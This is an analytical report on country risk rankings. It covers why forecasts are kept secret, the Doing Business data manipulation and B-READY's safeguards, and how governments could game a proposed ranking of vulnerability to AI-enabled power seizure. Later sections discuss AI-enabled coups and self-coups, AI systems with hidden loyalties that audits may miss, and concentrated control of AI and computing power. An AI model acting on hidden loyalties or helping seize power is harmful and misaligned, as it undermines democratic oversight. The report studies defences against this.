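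These risks are plausible, but nobody seems to have documented a coup that a public forecast helped to cause. The probabilities are also too low to serve as a signal, since an officer who reads that his country has a 2 percent chance of a coup this month learns mainly that his colleagues probably won't attempt one. A country's place on a list could also raise its coup risk more slowly, if it leads investors or donors to leave. Their departure would hurt the economy, and poor countries have more coups than rich ones.

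### Why governments and international bodies keep forecasts confidential

Governments also make such forecasts, mostly for their own use. In 1994 the US government set up a group of academics, now called the Political Instability Task Force, which the CIA has funded. The group has published its methods, its historical data and tests of its models, but not its current list of countries at risk. The European Union explains how it calculates its conflict risk index but keeps its staff's assessments of individual countries confidential. The United Nations' office on genocide prevention publishes the risk factors it looks for, but no ranking.

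The International Monetary Fund has the clearest reason for secrecy. Twice a year it meets finance ministers and central bankers behind closed doors to present an exercise on unlikely but severe economic dangers. If the Fund announced that a country's banks were fragile, depositors might rush to withdraw their money, and the banks would fail.

Officials have other reasons to keep warnings of political violence private. A diplomat who wants to talk a president out of a crackdown needs to be able to meet him, and publicly naming him as a likely killer would make that harder. Publicity may also endanger people inside the country who supply information. In April 2014 somebody leaked a confidential UN cable reporting allegations that Burundian generals were arming the ruling party's youth wing. Burundi's government responded by expelling the UN's security chief in the country, a year before Burundi's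 political crisis turned violent.

Outsiders can't check a confidential forecast or ask why nobody acted on it, and a government can quietly ignore a warning that only a few officials have seen. Secrecy may also suit the states being assessed. In 2000 a UN panel proposed a unit to collect and analyse information about looming conflicts, but member states blocked it, partly because some feared the unit would spy on them. The African Union's Peace and Security Council has complained that members deny credible warnings about their own countries.

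### Few governments protest

Public complaints about these lists are hard to find, though there are many about democracy ratings. The best-known case began in 2005, when the US National Intelligence Council released a paper from a conference of Africa specialists. It mentioned Nigeria's outright collapse as one thing that could go badly wrong within 15 years. Newspapers reported this as an American prediction, and President Olusegun Obasanjo publicly rejected it. He was probably reacting less to the paper's content than to its source, a body that advises the US president.

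The Fund for Peace's one concession was to rename its Failed States Index in 2014, because arguments over the word "failed" were distracting readers from the contents.

Governments likely have several reasons for their silence about the Early Warning Project's ranking. No donor has published an eligibility threshold that depends on it, and few voters have heard of it. A government near the top is often fighting a war and has more pressing worries, and protesting would draw attention to the listing. These reasons would weaken if a list became famous or if money came to depend on it, so the silence so far is not good evidence that a more prominent list would meet as little resistance.

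### Why such forecasts are hard to defend

Nigeria didn't collapse by 2020, but this doesn't prove Obasanjo right, because the paper had described collapse only as a possibility. If a forecaster accurately gives a country a 10 percent chance of a coup, we should expect no coup nine times out of ten.

Testing whether a forecasting method works requires checking many forecasts. Jack Goldstone and colleagues from the Political Instability Task Force did this in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010). Of 21 outbreaks of serious instability between 1995 and 2004, 18 came in countries that their model had placed in the riskiest fifth, which is impressive for such rare events. But that fifth contained about 32 of some 160 countries, and there were only about two outbreaks a year. So in a typical year, about 30 governments could have truthfully complained that the model had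 put them in its riskiest group and nothing had happened.

Forecasts are even harder to evaluate if people act on them. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives each of 40 countries a 10 percent chance of mass killing, so four mass killings are expected. Diplomats read the list and prevent two of them. The other two occur, and the forecaster seems to have overstated the risk by a factor of two. A second forecaster who said 10 percent when the true risk was 5 percent, and whom everybody ignored, would have the same record. If the first forecaster then adjusts the model to fit what happened, next year's warnings will be too mild.

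Kenya shows how hard it is to tell these cases apart. More than 1,000 people died in violence after its election in December 2007. Before the next election, in March 2013, many organisations warned that this could happen again, and the authorities and local groups spent heavily on policing, mediation and appeals for calm. The election passed with little violence. The warnings may have saved many lives, or they may have been mistaken, since the two leaders whose supporters had fought each other in 2007 were by then running on the same ticket.

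Researchers could separate the two explanations by publishing warnings for some countries, chosen at random, and sealing the rest until later, but few people would agree to withhold a warning of mass killing for an experiment. The explanations are a little easier to separate for sovereign credit ratings, because daily bond prices show what investors thought before and after an announcement, while there is no comparable daily price for the risk of a coup.

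## Which safeguards protect a ranking from pressure

Secrecy can protect a forecast from angry governments, but the producer of a public ranking needs other defences. In September 2021, two reports proposed some for Doing Business, one by Alfaro and colleagues, the outside economists who reviewed its methods, and one by Machen and colleagues, the lawyers who traced the altered data. The World Bank closed Doing Business before anyone could try most of these proposals, but its successor, Business Ready (B-READY), adopted several and is the best available test of them.

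No case of altered B-READY data seems to have become public. This is only weak evidence that the safeguards work, because almost three years passed before the public learned about the changes to China's data in Doing Business.

### Separating the ranking from sales and lending

World Bank staff who sell advice to a government, or negotiate loans with it, want that government to rank well. Alfaro and colleagues recommended that the Bank ban paid advice on raising scores, strictly separate the ranking's staff, managers and consultants from its operations, and stop country directors from overseeing or approving the report. With these changes, the Bank would lose some fees, and governments would lose the advisers who knew the indicators best.

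B-READY's separation looks weaker than this. A sister project applies the same method to several cities within a country, usually at the government's request. The World Bank's *Subnational Business Ready (B-READY) Manual and Guide* (2025) calls this work "demand-driven and client-facing", and governments can pay for it through the same kind of advisory contract that caused trouble before. The two projects belong to the same department and can share staff and budget if both managers agree. In a country's largest business city, the preferred practice is for both to use the same experts.

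A government can be a paying client of the department that scores it, even though a study of cities isn't a contract to raise a country's global score and the manual forbids hiring government-affiliated firms to recruit experts.

### Hiding draft ranks and controlling late changes

Machen and colleagues suggested that nobody outside the Doing Business team should see the ranks until the report was final. Country specialists could still check their own country's data, because they couldn't work out its rank without the data for every other country. Under this rule, the president's aides in 2017 would have known that China's score had improved, but not that its rank was about to fall to 85th. The rule would have done less to stop Simeon Djankov in 2019, because he ran the department that produced the ranking.

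In the global B-READY project, according to the manual, only the contributor who gave an answer can change it, and staff can't modify the results. This addresses what happened in 2017, when staff gave China more credit for a law whose effect experts disagreed about. B-READY normally uses the median of the experts' answers, and goes back to the experts if the answers diverge too much.

A rule that protects the data from the Bank's managers also gives staff less room to act when they suspect a government of coaching contributors, as Djankov suspected in Azerbaijan.

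B-READY's database also keeps an audit trail, according to the World Bank's *Frequently Asked Questions*. This takes little effort, but it only helps if somebody outside the chain of command reads it. That reader would need to see the reason for each change and the evidence behind it, because the direction of the changes wouldn't have been enough to expose the China case. If honest corrections were equally likely to raise or lower a score, three corrections would all raise it one time in eight.

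The World Bank also has rules for contact with governments. Officials can meet the B-READY team to ask about data, but the meeting can't change the data, and the team shares its schedule of bilateral meetings. The rules also allow high-level contact at the Bank's spring and annual meetings. At the annual meetings in October 2017, a senior Chinese official said he hoped Doing Business, B-READY's predecessor, would better reflect China. The schedule covers the team's meetings, so it probably wouldn't include an official's dinner with the Bank's chief executive.

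### Fixing the method in advance

A ranking's producer can choose who benefits if it can change the method after seeing the results. Doing Business staff believed that the World Bank didn't allow a method change to take effect in the cycle in which it was announced, but when Djankov made such a change, none of them could point to a written rule against it.

Machen and colleagues suggested requiring senior management to authorise changes of method, so that no single manager could abuse this power. That might have stopped Djankov in 2019. It would have helped little in 2017, when the people looking for a more favourable method worked for the president and the chief executive. A fixed deadline for changes of method is better protection, because it binds senior management as well. Its drawbacks are that a known flaw may have to stay for another year and that governments have more time to tailor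 their reforms to what the ranking measures.

The World Bank publishes a handbook for each edition of B-READY, but it is still refining the method during the project's first three years. It has dropped some categories because the data hardly varied or too few people could give an informed answer, according to the Bank's *Development of B-READY Project*.

Even a sensible change in method can affect countries unequally. In the 2025 edition, the standard foreign company had start-up capital of ten times the country's average income. In the 2026 edition, it has $500,000 everywhere. Where average income is $50,000, nothing changes, but where it is $2,000, the company's capital rises from $20,000 to $500,000. If the poorer country charges registration fees in proportion to capital, the measured fee will be 25 times higher even though the law hasn't changed. Until the method stops changing, a change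 in a country's score won't be good evidence that the country has reformed.

### Anonymous contributors and open data

Alfaro and colleagues wanted every contributor to be anonymous and advised the Bank not to collect data in any country where it couldn't guarantee this. That would protect contributors from retaliation, but it would probably leave gaps in the data where governments are most repressive. Anonymity also prevents readers from judging the experts for themselves, which is one of India's complaints about V-Dem.

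The panel also wanted many more contributors, chosen at random from everyone with suitable qualifications. B-READY only partly does this. It consults three to five private experts for each questionnaire, or as few as two in countries with under a million people. Doing Business averaged more contributors per topic, though the totals aren't directly comparable because B-READY uses several questionnaires for some topics. Still, only a few experts answer any one B-READY question.

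Using the median of experts' answers instead of the average protects a ranking a little. Suppose five lawyers say that registering a company takes 20, 22, 25, 28 and 30 days. If officials persuade the lawyer who said 30 to say 5, the average falls from 25 to 20 days, but the median falls only to 22. To bring the median down to 5, they would have to persuade three of the five lawyers. If there were only three lawyers, they would have to persuade two. With two lawyers, the median is the same as the average, so a single false answer moves it by half of that answer's error.

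Governments can also fill in the questionnaires, though their answers don't count towards the score. If a government disagrees with the private experts, the Bank invites the experts to reconsider. The experts can refuse to change their answers, but they may guess who disagreed with them.

B-READY's firm surveys are harder to manipulate because they cover between 150 and more than 1,000 firms in each economy, but they are also expensive. The World Bank planned to expand them from 15 to 60 economies a year (*Business Ready (B-READY) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, 2023), which would still reach each economy only once every three years. The surveys mostly cover how well things work for firms, so the scores for laws and public services still depend on a few experts.

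Open data conflicts with anonymity. Alfaro and colleagues wanted the Bank to publish every expert's answers without names, along with the code that turned them into scores. But an official in a small country may know every lawyer who handles bankruptcies, and so could guess who gave which answers. Even summary figures can reveal individual answers. If there are only two experts, anyone who knows the median and the gap between their answers can work out both.

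The Bank says it publishes all of B-READY's granular data and the tools to reproduce its results. This lets outsiders catch mistakes in the calculations, but it wouldn't necessarily expose tampering. If staff alter an entry before publication, outsiders will reproduce the altered score. To catch this, someone has to compare the entry with the experts' original answers, which could put the experts in danger if made public. A reasonable compromise is to publish the country-level data and let a few outside auditors see the individual answers in confidence. Machen and colleagues made a similar proposal, to give external researchers access to the underlying data.

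### Outside audits

A single audit of past editions can give people too much confidence in a ranking. Morck and Shou found no tampering in the editions they checked, and the Bank then vouched for the integrity of staff who had already altered a later edition.

Alfaro and colleagues proposed a permanent outside board that would review the choice of contributors and replicate the whole report every year before publication. This is a much stronger check, but it takes time and money and exposes draft results to more people, which conflicts with the embargo on ranks. The Bank could replace country names with codes, though a board member might still recognise a country from its laws.

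Machen and colleagues made a weaker request, for routine audits by someone independent of the Doing Business team, who could still be a Bank employee. The Bank's description of B-READY's safeguards doesn't mention an outside board. It does mention an advisory group that helped decide which indicators should earn points, but the group's members come from the Bank and the International Monetary Fund.

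Some campaigners thought the Bank shouldn't have started again so soon. Tax Justice Network's *What the BEEP* (2022) accused it of "indecent haste", and Bretton Woods Project's *B-Ready for more ill-founded private-sector solutions* (2023) complained that the Bank had ignored calls to hold an independent evaluation first. Both groups also objected to the project's purpose, so a clean audit probably wouldn't have satisfied them.

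### Protecting staff and varying the funding

Most of these safeguards depend on staff being willing to report breaches. Machen and colleagues recommended publicising the Bank's rules against retaliation, giving staff several ways to report concerns and reconsidering the use of short-term contracts. Permanent staff cost more and are harder to replace, but they are less vulnerable to pressure because a manager can't remove them by letting a contract lapse.

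B-READY has ethics and compliance functions within its team. That makes advice easy to get, but it may not reassure someone who wants to report the team's director. In 2020 staff spoke up only after Djankov had left. A reporting channel outside the management chain would have a better chance of working while the manager is still in the job.

Funding from several sources can help protect a non-profit's ranking. Private donors kept Freedom House's global rating going after the US grant cuts. Several funders provide less protection if they are likely to leave together, as when the United States and European governments cut democracy aid at around the same time. Each new funder is also another organisation that the producer may hesitate to offend. Neither 2021 report recommended varied funding, and it wouldn't have helped Doing Business as much, because the pressure came from the Bank's shareholders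 and clients, and the Bank couldn't replace its shareholders.

### Dropping the overall rank

Alfaro and colleagues recommended abolishing the overall score and the ranks, partly because ranks had been at the centre of both the Chile dispute and the later manipulation. They also argued that by ranking countries, the Bank prescribes policy. For example, it has to decide whether it is good or bad that a court can seize a defendant's movable property before trial. Justin Sandefur, a member of the panel, had publicly urged the Bank three years earlier to drop the rankings, but outside reviewers had also recommended this in 2013.

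The Bank's management had rejected the 2013 advice because it thought the report would lose influence and other people would publish rankings anyway. B-READY publishes scores for three pillars (regulation, public services and efficiency) and ten topics, but no overall score. It sorts economies into five equal groups on each pillar and topic. The grouping makes small changes to the data less valuable. With about 20 of the 101 economies in each group, a change as small as the one to China's score in 2017 will usually leave a country in the same group.

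Management was right that others would do the ranking. *World Bank launches new business climate survey*, Lawder's Reuters report on the first edition, immediately named Hungary, Estonia and Singapore as the economies in the "top spots". The Bank makes this easy, because its 2025 report names the leader on each pillar and some of the report's charts use the average of each economy's three pillar scores, which is effectively an overall score.

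Governments have also made their own calculations. The Manila Times reported that a Philippine official welcomed the country's 53rd place, but that rank does not show how very uneven the country's results were. According to Liveable Cities (2026), the Philippines was in the top 25 percent for regulation but the bottom 20 percent for efficiency.

Azerbaijan's central bank announced that the country ranked first out of 101 in financial services, with 87.2 points (AZERTAC, *Azerbaijan Tops Financial Services Category in World Bank Business Ready Assessment*, 2025). The claim may well be accurate, but the central bank chose the topic that reflected best on its own work.

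Alfaro and colleagues expected unofficial rankings, and thought the Bank and its clients would take them less seriously. That would be an improvement, since the Bank wouldn't be vouching for a single number. But a government that cares about its unofficial rank can still press the Bank over the underlying scores.

### Influence and exposure to pressure

The case for keeping ranks is that they get governments to act. The Independent Evaluation Group notes that Doing Business celebrated its "top reformers", and the World Bank drew on the project in 681 lending operations worth $15.5 billion.

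B-READY has had some influence without an official rank. MyJoyOnline reported that senior officials in Ghana met business leaders and Bank staff to discuss results that included 72 percent for financial services and 34 points for market competition. *PHL to 'do more' after 53rd rank in B-READY report* (Alberto, 2026) quoted the Philippine finance secretary promising to improve "implementation, service quality, and operational efficiency". These were the country's weaker areas, so he had evidently looked beyond its overall place. But meetings and promises are much weaker evidence of influence than the reform committees that governments had for Doing Business.

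The attention that pushes a government to reform also gives it a reason to pressure the ranking's producer. The producer can attract less attention or make pressure less likely to work, and the two responses have different effects. Suppose a government values a better result at 10 units. Reform would achieve that result but take effort worth 6 units. Pressuring the producer would take effort worth only 2 units, but it works half the time.

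| | Net gain from reform | Expected net gain from pressure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full attention, weak safeguards | 10 − 6 = 4 | 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3 |
| Half the attention, weak safeguards | 5 − 6 = −1 | 0.5 × 5 − 2 = 0.5 |
| Full attention, strong safeguards (pressure works one time in ten) | 10 − 6 = 4 | 0.1 × 10 − 2 = −1 |

In the example, halving the attention a ranking gets ends the government's reform, but pressure takes so little effort that it remains worthwhile. Strong safeguards end the pressure and leave the reason to reform intact. The result would be different if reform were easier than pressure, and removing ranks from the publication also makes small alterations less useful, besides reducing attention. But the example suggests that a producer should first make its data hard to change, and give up influence only if it can't.

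The World Bank had good reason to give up the rank, because its staff answer to managers who need the support of the governments being scored. No database rule can change that. An independent institute with secure funding has a better case for keeping a rank.

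## How states could game a ranking of vulnerability to AI-enabled power seizure

Independent staff and a locked database can stop a government from changing a ranking's data, but not from passing laws that it never applies. Passing such laws would probably be the easiest way to gain points in a ranking of vulnerability to AI-enabled power seizure, because laws are public, while armies, ministries and AI companies keep much of what they do with AI secret.

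As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a ranking of vulnerability to AI-enabled power seizure. A few indices measure related things, and governments already advertise their places in some AI rankings. Any account of how governments would game one on power seizure is an inference from those cases and from older rankings such as Doing Business.

### The closest existing indices

CORDA, a student group, has published a pilot index that is close to a ranking of vulnerability to AI-enabled power seizure. Snell, Mohamed and colleagues describe it in *AI-amplified democratic backsliding*. The index scores 27 countries on how exposed their democracies are to being weakened by AI. It covers five causes: economic inequality, polluted information, splits among elites, regulators who can't keep up, and polarisation. Denmark has the best score, 86.2, and China the worst, 28.6.

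The CORDA index covers democratic backsliding, which is broader than power seizure, and it doesn't yet measure how the executive branch uses AI, which matters a great deal for power seizure. Of its 117 indicators, 88 describe the general health of a democracy and only 29 concern AI. A government therefore probably couldn't climb far by passing AI laws, but the index is close to an ordinary democracy rating. The top ten are all liberal democracies, though Forethought thinks established democracies are exposed to AI-enabled coups too. The order also depends on how the scores are averaged. New Zealand ranks 10th with a simple average and 19th with a geometric mean, because it does relatively poorly on polarisation.

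*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), which compares AI systems that help authoritarian rule, found that features such as gaps in oversight and the merging of administrative and military systems don't correspond neatly to regime type. This is another reason not to use democracy scores as a proxy for the risk.

The Global Index on Responsible AI covers 135 countries and examines AI policy in much more detail. It doesn't measure vulnerability to a seizure of power, but its scoring shows how much a government could raise its score by publishing documents. Under the formula in *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026), a country can earn up to 16 points on each of 17 policy topics for written frameworks, such as laws and strategies, and up to 6 for government initiatives. Up to 12 of the 16 points depend on the type of document. Provisions for carrying it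 out, such as an implementing body and monitoring, earn at most one point.

Each initiative earns two points, up to three initiatives, so three training workshops count as much as three oversight bodies. Governments also mostly provide workshops. The report on the results, *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026), found training courses or workshops in 70 countries and independent oversight bodies in 28. Where a country had an active framework on a topic, it found evidence of implementation only 55 percent of the time. Adeleke and colleagues acknowledge that the index doesn't assess whether any of these measures work.

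A third index, CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values*, now rates 80 countries' AI policies and practices against democratic values. Tech Policy Press' *Key Findings from the Artificial Intelligence and Democracy Values Index* names implementation and enforcement as the main remaining challenges.

### How governments use AI rankings

Governments pay more public attention to rankings of how well they are doing at AI. The Government AI Readiness Index, from the British consultancy Oxford Insights, scores 195 governments on how prepared they are to use AI. In *+14 spots in a year*, Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation celebrates the country's rise in the 2025 edition and declares a mission to be among the top three countries for adopting AI in the public sector. The ministry is aiming for a rank, though not specifically on this index.

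Egypt also rose 14 places, to 51st. It scored a perfect 100 for policy capacity, level with the United Kingdom, Serbia and Australia, but 57.5 overall, according to Middle East AI News' *Egypt ranks first in Africa for government AI readiness*. Its overall score rose by only 1.9 points, and Oxford Insights introduced a new method that year, so the 14-place rise is weak evidence of improvement. The Philippines climbed seven places to 49th while scoring low on AI infrastructure and resilience, according to Cruz (2025), in *Philippines improves seven spots in Government AI Readiness Index*. Türkiye came 53rd, although The Astana Times' *South and Central Asia Steps Up AI Readiness* says Oxford Insights noted unfulfilled commitments from its earlier national strategy.

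At Davos in January 2026, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, rejected a description of India as a second-tier AI power by pointing out that Stanford University's comparison of countries' strength in AI placed it third.

None of these boasts and goals shows gaming, but they suggest how governments might respond to a new AI ranking. CADE's *Oxford's Government AI Readiness Index 2025 released* notes that high scorers tend to have clear national strategies and defined accountability structures, so a government that wants to climb has a reason to write a strategy. It can also choose which index to quote, because their results often differ. A comparison of seven AI readiness indices, cited in *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (2026), found an average correlation of only 33 to 47 percent.

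A vulnerability ranking would also conflict with these readiness indices. A government scores higher on readiness for putting AI into its ministries, but it might score worse on vulnerability if it did so without checks on who controls the systems. A government that wanted to do well in both could advertise the new systems and say little about who can give them orders.

### What a government could change on paper

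To protect against AI-enabled coups, Forethought recommends that governments and developers agree rules on what AI may be used for, back those rules with technical checks, and spread information, decisions and access to AI among several independent bodies. This advice is mainly for democracies. The six indicators below adapt it to a ranking, and the ways states could game those indicators are inferences.

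| Indicator | What a government could change on paper | What it could hide | Evidence of practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laws on military and police use of AI | Ban any one person from commanding too many AI systems, with an exception for emergencies | Who can really give the orders | Cleared inspectors compare command permissions with the law |
| Outside audit of government AI | Require yearly audits, but choose the auditor and the systems | Systems left out, and bad findings | The auditor chooses what to examine, and agencies fix what it finds |
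| Legislative oversight of procurement | Give a committee the right to review contracts | Secret contracts, or large ones split into small ones | Opposition members see full contracts and have stopped or changed some |
| Spread of control over computing power | Divide data centres among several companies | Common owners, or powers to take over the machines | Ownership records, and tests of who can grant or cut off access |
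| Protection for people who report abuse | Pass a law against retaliation that leaves out secret work | Dismissals and lost security clearances | What happened to people who reported, and to their reports |
| Disclosure of AI deployment | Open a public register and fill it with harmless systems | Police, intelligence and military systems | Auditors check the register against budgets and contracts |

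Security exemptions matter more in a ranking of vulnerability to power seizure than in most rankings, because a law that exempts the army leaves out one of the main dangers. The Global Index on Responsible AI deducts 10 percent of a framework's points if it exempts defence and security, so a perfect 16 becomes 14.4. That deduction may be reasonable in an index that also covers gender equality and AI literacy, but a ranking of vulnerability to power seizure should give a law that exempts the army very few points.

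Few governments have rules for AI procurement, even on paper. Adams and colleagues found that 26 percent of 135 countries had a framework for buying AI fairly and accountably, and that only 15 countries had both a policy and a government initiative. Where rules exist, a government could satisfy them without gaining much protection. For example, the law might require the army to buy from at least three suppliers. If all three build their products on one developer's AI, a flaw or hidden loyalty in that AI would affect everything the army bought. Forethought therefore wants several independent developers as well as several suppliers.

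Control over computing power has a similar problem. A common measure of concentration adds up the squares of each holder's share. With five companies holding 20 percent each, it comes to

5 × 0.2² = 0.20

Now suppose that an emergency law lets the president direct three of the companies. They should count as one holder with 60 percent:

0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.44

Concentration has more than doubled although nobody has sold any machines, so a ranking producer that looked only at ownership would miss the change. National figures can also mislead because a government or company can rent computing power abroad. In a country with almost no data centres, computing power might look safely spread out or dangerously concentrated for reasons that have little to do with who could seize power there.

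A rule against retaliation may do little to protect people who report abuse, as the World Bank's staff found with Doing Business. The number of reports is also a poor measure, because an agency's staff may file none when there is nothing to report or when they are too frightened to speak. If a ministry replaces most of its staff with AI systems, fewer people are left to notice and report abuse, so the protection could shrink while the law and the country's score for it stay the same.

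A government could most easily appear to be acting on the risk by disclosing the algorithms it uses. Only 18 percent of countries require this, according to Adams and colleagues, so almost any register of algorithms would stand out. Canada and the Netherlands both have one. Even a register with 400 entries would be little evidence about the risk of a coup if it listed only chatbots that answer routine questions, such as how to get a parking permit.

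Audits are the hardest of the six to judge, even when the government cooperates. Forethought says auditors looking for hidden loyalties in an AI system should have full access to its internals and training data, and ideally to the code that trained it. It also says that detecting such loyalties could be very difficult and needs more research. An honest auditor with full access might therefore still miss them, so when an audit finds nothing, the ranking should credit the government more for allowing the audit than for being safe.

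### An invented case

Suppose a country scores 40 out of 100, its average across the six indicators, and inspectors have confirmed that the indicator scores reflect practice. The government then passes four statutes in a year, and a ranking producer that reads only the law raises the four matching indicators by 45 points each.

| Indicator | Before | After the statutes | Verified practice only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
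| Military and police use | 35 | 80 | 41 |
| Outside audit | 30 | 75 | 30 |
| Legislative oversight | 45 | 90 | 69 |
| Computing power | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Protection for reporting abuse | 40 | 85 | 46 |
| Disclosure | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| **Average** | **40** | **70** | **46** |

The inspectors return and find that the legislature has used its new power to block a contract, which they score at 24 points. They give 6 points each to the army, for dividing command of its drones in one region, and to the new complaints office, for investigating one case. The government hasn't yet appointed an auditor, so the audit law earns no points. The total of 36 points, divided across six indicators, raises the average by 6.

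Suppose the country's four neighbours score 45, 52, 58 and 66. The country would rise from last place to first if the ranking scored its statutes, but only one place if it scored verified practice.

The 24-point gap between 70 and 46 may have causes other than cheating by the government. Some of it may be delay, because appointing an auditor and reorganising an army take time, and some may be real progress that the inspectors couldn't confirm. If the gap is still 24 points three years later, deception or neglect becomes a better explanation.

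Governments could also game measures of practice. If the producer gives points for blocked contracts, a ministry can send the committee a bad contract that it never meant to sign. This takes more effort than drafting a statute, and it works only if the committee's members are fooled or complicit, so verified practice should still be harder to fake than law. But the producer would need to find out what the committee blocked and what the ministry did next.

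### Evidence that is secret or in private hands

Inspectors in the invented case could visit an army and see who commanded its drones. In reality, most governments would refuse, some with good reason, because the information would help an enemy. Doing Business never faced this problem because the information it collected, such as the fee for registering a company, wasn't militarily sensitive.

The producer must then decide how to treat missing data. Snell and colleagues chose not to penalise countries for missing indicators, and they describe this as a limitation of their data. This is sensible for a pilot, but a prominent ranking that did the same would reward secrecy. If a country scores 80, 70 and 20 on three indicators, its average is about 57. If the government withholds the data behind the 20, the average rises to 75. The CORDA index sets a 30 percent limit on missing data, which should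 restrict how much a government could gain this way. Treating missing data as zero would remove the reward, but would also punish poor countries that simply don't collect the data.

Relying on public evidence of misuse has the opposite fault, because it catches open governments more easily. Adams and colleagues found credible evidence that 35 countries had used AI in ways that posed unacceptable risks to rights or democracy, and more than half of the evidence concerned mass biometric surveillance. Their list includes China and Belarus, but also Canada and the Netherlands, both of which they praise for disclosing government algorithms. They acknowledge that more transparent countries may be easier to catch.

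The penalty for being caught is small. One documented case takes 4 percent off a country's score, and four or more take off 10 percent, so a country on 60 points would fall to 54 at worst. A larger penalty would better match the seriousness of the abuse, but it would also give governments a stronger reason to hide it.

Companies hold much of the other evidence, such as who used which AI system, for what purpose and with how much computing power. *AI Behind Closed Doors* warns that companies' internal use of their most advanced systems could concentrate power without outsiders seeing any warning sign. A government may not have this information about domestic companies, and it is even less likely to have it about foreign suppliers. A low score could therefore reflect a company's refusal to answer, while a high score could rest on the word of a company that may want the government's next contract.

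A producer could get around some of this secrecy by asking who has seen the evidence. Forethought wants companies to share sensitive information with legislators from all major parties, expert bodies and independent auditors, even when they can't publish it. A producer could ask an opposition legislator whether she received the full contract and whether anyone answered her questions, and she could reply without revealing a secret. This wouldn't work where the opposition is powerless or the law forbids her to say even that much. She also may not know what the ministry left out.

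### Concentrating power in the name of preventing coups

Governments can reduce the danger from one group by giving more power to another. Rulers have long protected themselves against their generals by promoting loyal officers and creating rival security forces. This can make a military coup less likely while making the ruler harder to remove.

AI makes new versions of this bargain possible. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that a country's own leaders could use automated military forces to take power in a "self-coup". A president who fears that a technology company will seize power could put its most advanced AI under direct presidential control and describe the step as protection against a coup. Forethought expects that officials or company heads might demand exclusive access to the best systems "on security or productivity grounds".

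Here is an invented example of how such a takeover could improve a country's score. The figures are the chance that each group seizes power within ten years:

| Who might seize power | Before the takeover | After the takeover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company executives | 3% | 1% |
| Army officers | 3% | 1% |
| The president | 2% | 8% |
| All three, roughly | 8% | 10% |

A ranking that measured only threats to the government would show a fall from 6 percent to 2 percent, and the president could boast about it even though the total risk has gone up.

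The president's argument may still be partly right. Forethought accepts that centralising AI development in one project could reduce dangerous competition, leave more room for safety work, and make the technology harder for foreign adversaries to steal. But it thinks the risk of a coup counts against centralising, and that any central project should answer to several government bodies, including legislative committees and courts. So a ranking's producer couldn't treat every centralised project as a power grab. It would have to find out whether anyone outside the president's control can inspect the project, refuse an order and shut the project down.

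In an autocracy, that question undermines most of the six indicators. A ruler who controls parliament and the courts could give both full oversight of his AI systems, pass every law in the table, and be as free to act as before. *From Democracies to Autocracies* lists "symbolic safeguards" among the characteristics of authoritarianism that AI systems can further. To avoid rewarding such safeguards, a producer would have to judge whether the courts and parliament are independent, and would then face the same arguments about expert judgement as Freedom House and V-Dem.

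Control can also build up without any single step that looks like a seizure. *Pathways to Collapse*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how a faction could gain discretionary power as a government comes to depend on technical systems that the faction runs. Each new contract might look like a routine upgrade. A ranking that scored only each year's changes could rate a country well every year, so the producer would need to keep a record of who controls what and compare it with the record from several years earlier.

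## Who would oppose an AI power-seizure ranking, and what publishing it could cost

The governments whose AI most needs outside inspection are also the most able to punish an organisation that tries to inspect it. The United States and China have the most advanced AI, and both could score badly on some indicators. China has sanctioned Freedom House, and the United States has left International IDEA, though neither seems to have acted because of a score. How they would react to a ranking of vulnerability to AI-enabled power seizure has to be inferred from that history and from what they now say about AI.

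### Why Washington would object

The United States would probably lose points in a ranking that counted checks on the president. V-Dem lists it among 22 countries where the rule of law is deteriorating.

President Trump accepts that AI carries risks but rejects foreign control of it. At an Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, he said that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, and added, "we oppose any form of globalist regulation" (Hürriyet Daily News, *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'*, 2026). In September he had called for leaving AI "exactly where it is" (Gold, *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, 2026).

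A ranking regulates nobody, so these statements don't strictly rule one out. But the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assesses research and can't make rules either, and Trump still ordered the United States to leave it, along with the 65 other bodies on the Federal Register's list. The White House accused many of those bodies of promoting "radical climate policies, global governance, and ideological programs", according to JURIST's *Trump orders US withdrawal from 66 international organizations, including UN climate bodies* (2026).

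Washington could also reply that it is arranging its own scrutiny. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports, citing a White House announcement of 4 December, that American AI companies agreed with the administration to set minimum standards for AI oversight by 31 January 2027 and to hire an outside auditor to check that their models are safe. This would only partly answer a low score, because an auditor who checks a model's safety may not check which officials can command it.

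American officials may also have a commercial reason to object. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, argued against countries trying to "build and control every layer" of the AI supply chain at home, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). He urged them to form partnerships with other free-market economies. If a ranking took points off countries for depending on one foreign supplier, American officials could reasonably see it as advice to buy less American AI.

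### Why Beijing would object

China's leaders speak more favorably about outside oversight. Xi Jinping called in Shenzhen for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that China isn't opposed to international oversight within the United Nations framework.

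Neither position implies support for such a ranking. An army's AI would be under human control if one leader personally commanded all of it, but the country would be highly exposed to a seizure of power. Working through the UN would give China a say in who the overseers were. The UN's development agency stopped scoring countries on freedom after member states complained, so a UN body would be unlikely to publish a list that embarrassed China.

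China could also attack the method. It came last in the CORDA pilot index, and *AI-amplified democratic backsliding* explains that this partly reflects a deliberate choice. The index includes general measures of democracy so that authoritarian states score worse than democracies with the same AI capability. The assumption is that weaker AI is enough to pose a danger where power is already more concentrated. This is sensible, but a Chinese official could fairly say that the producer had decided much of the result in advance.

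The United States and China wouldn't necessarily oppose the ranking in the same way. Each could reject its own score and quote the other's.

### Countries that buy their AI abroad

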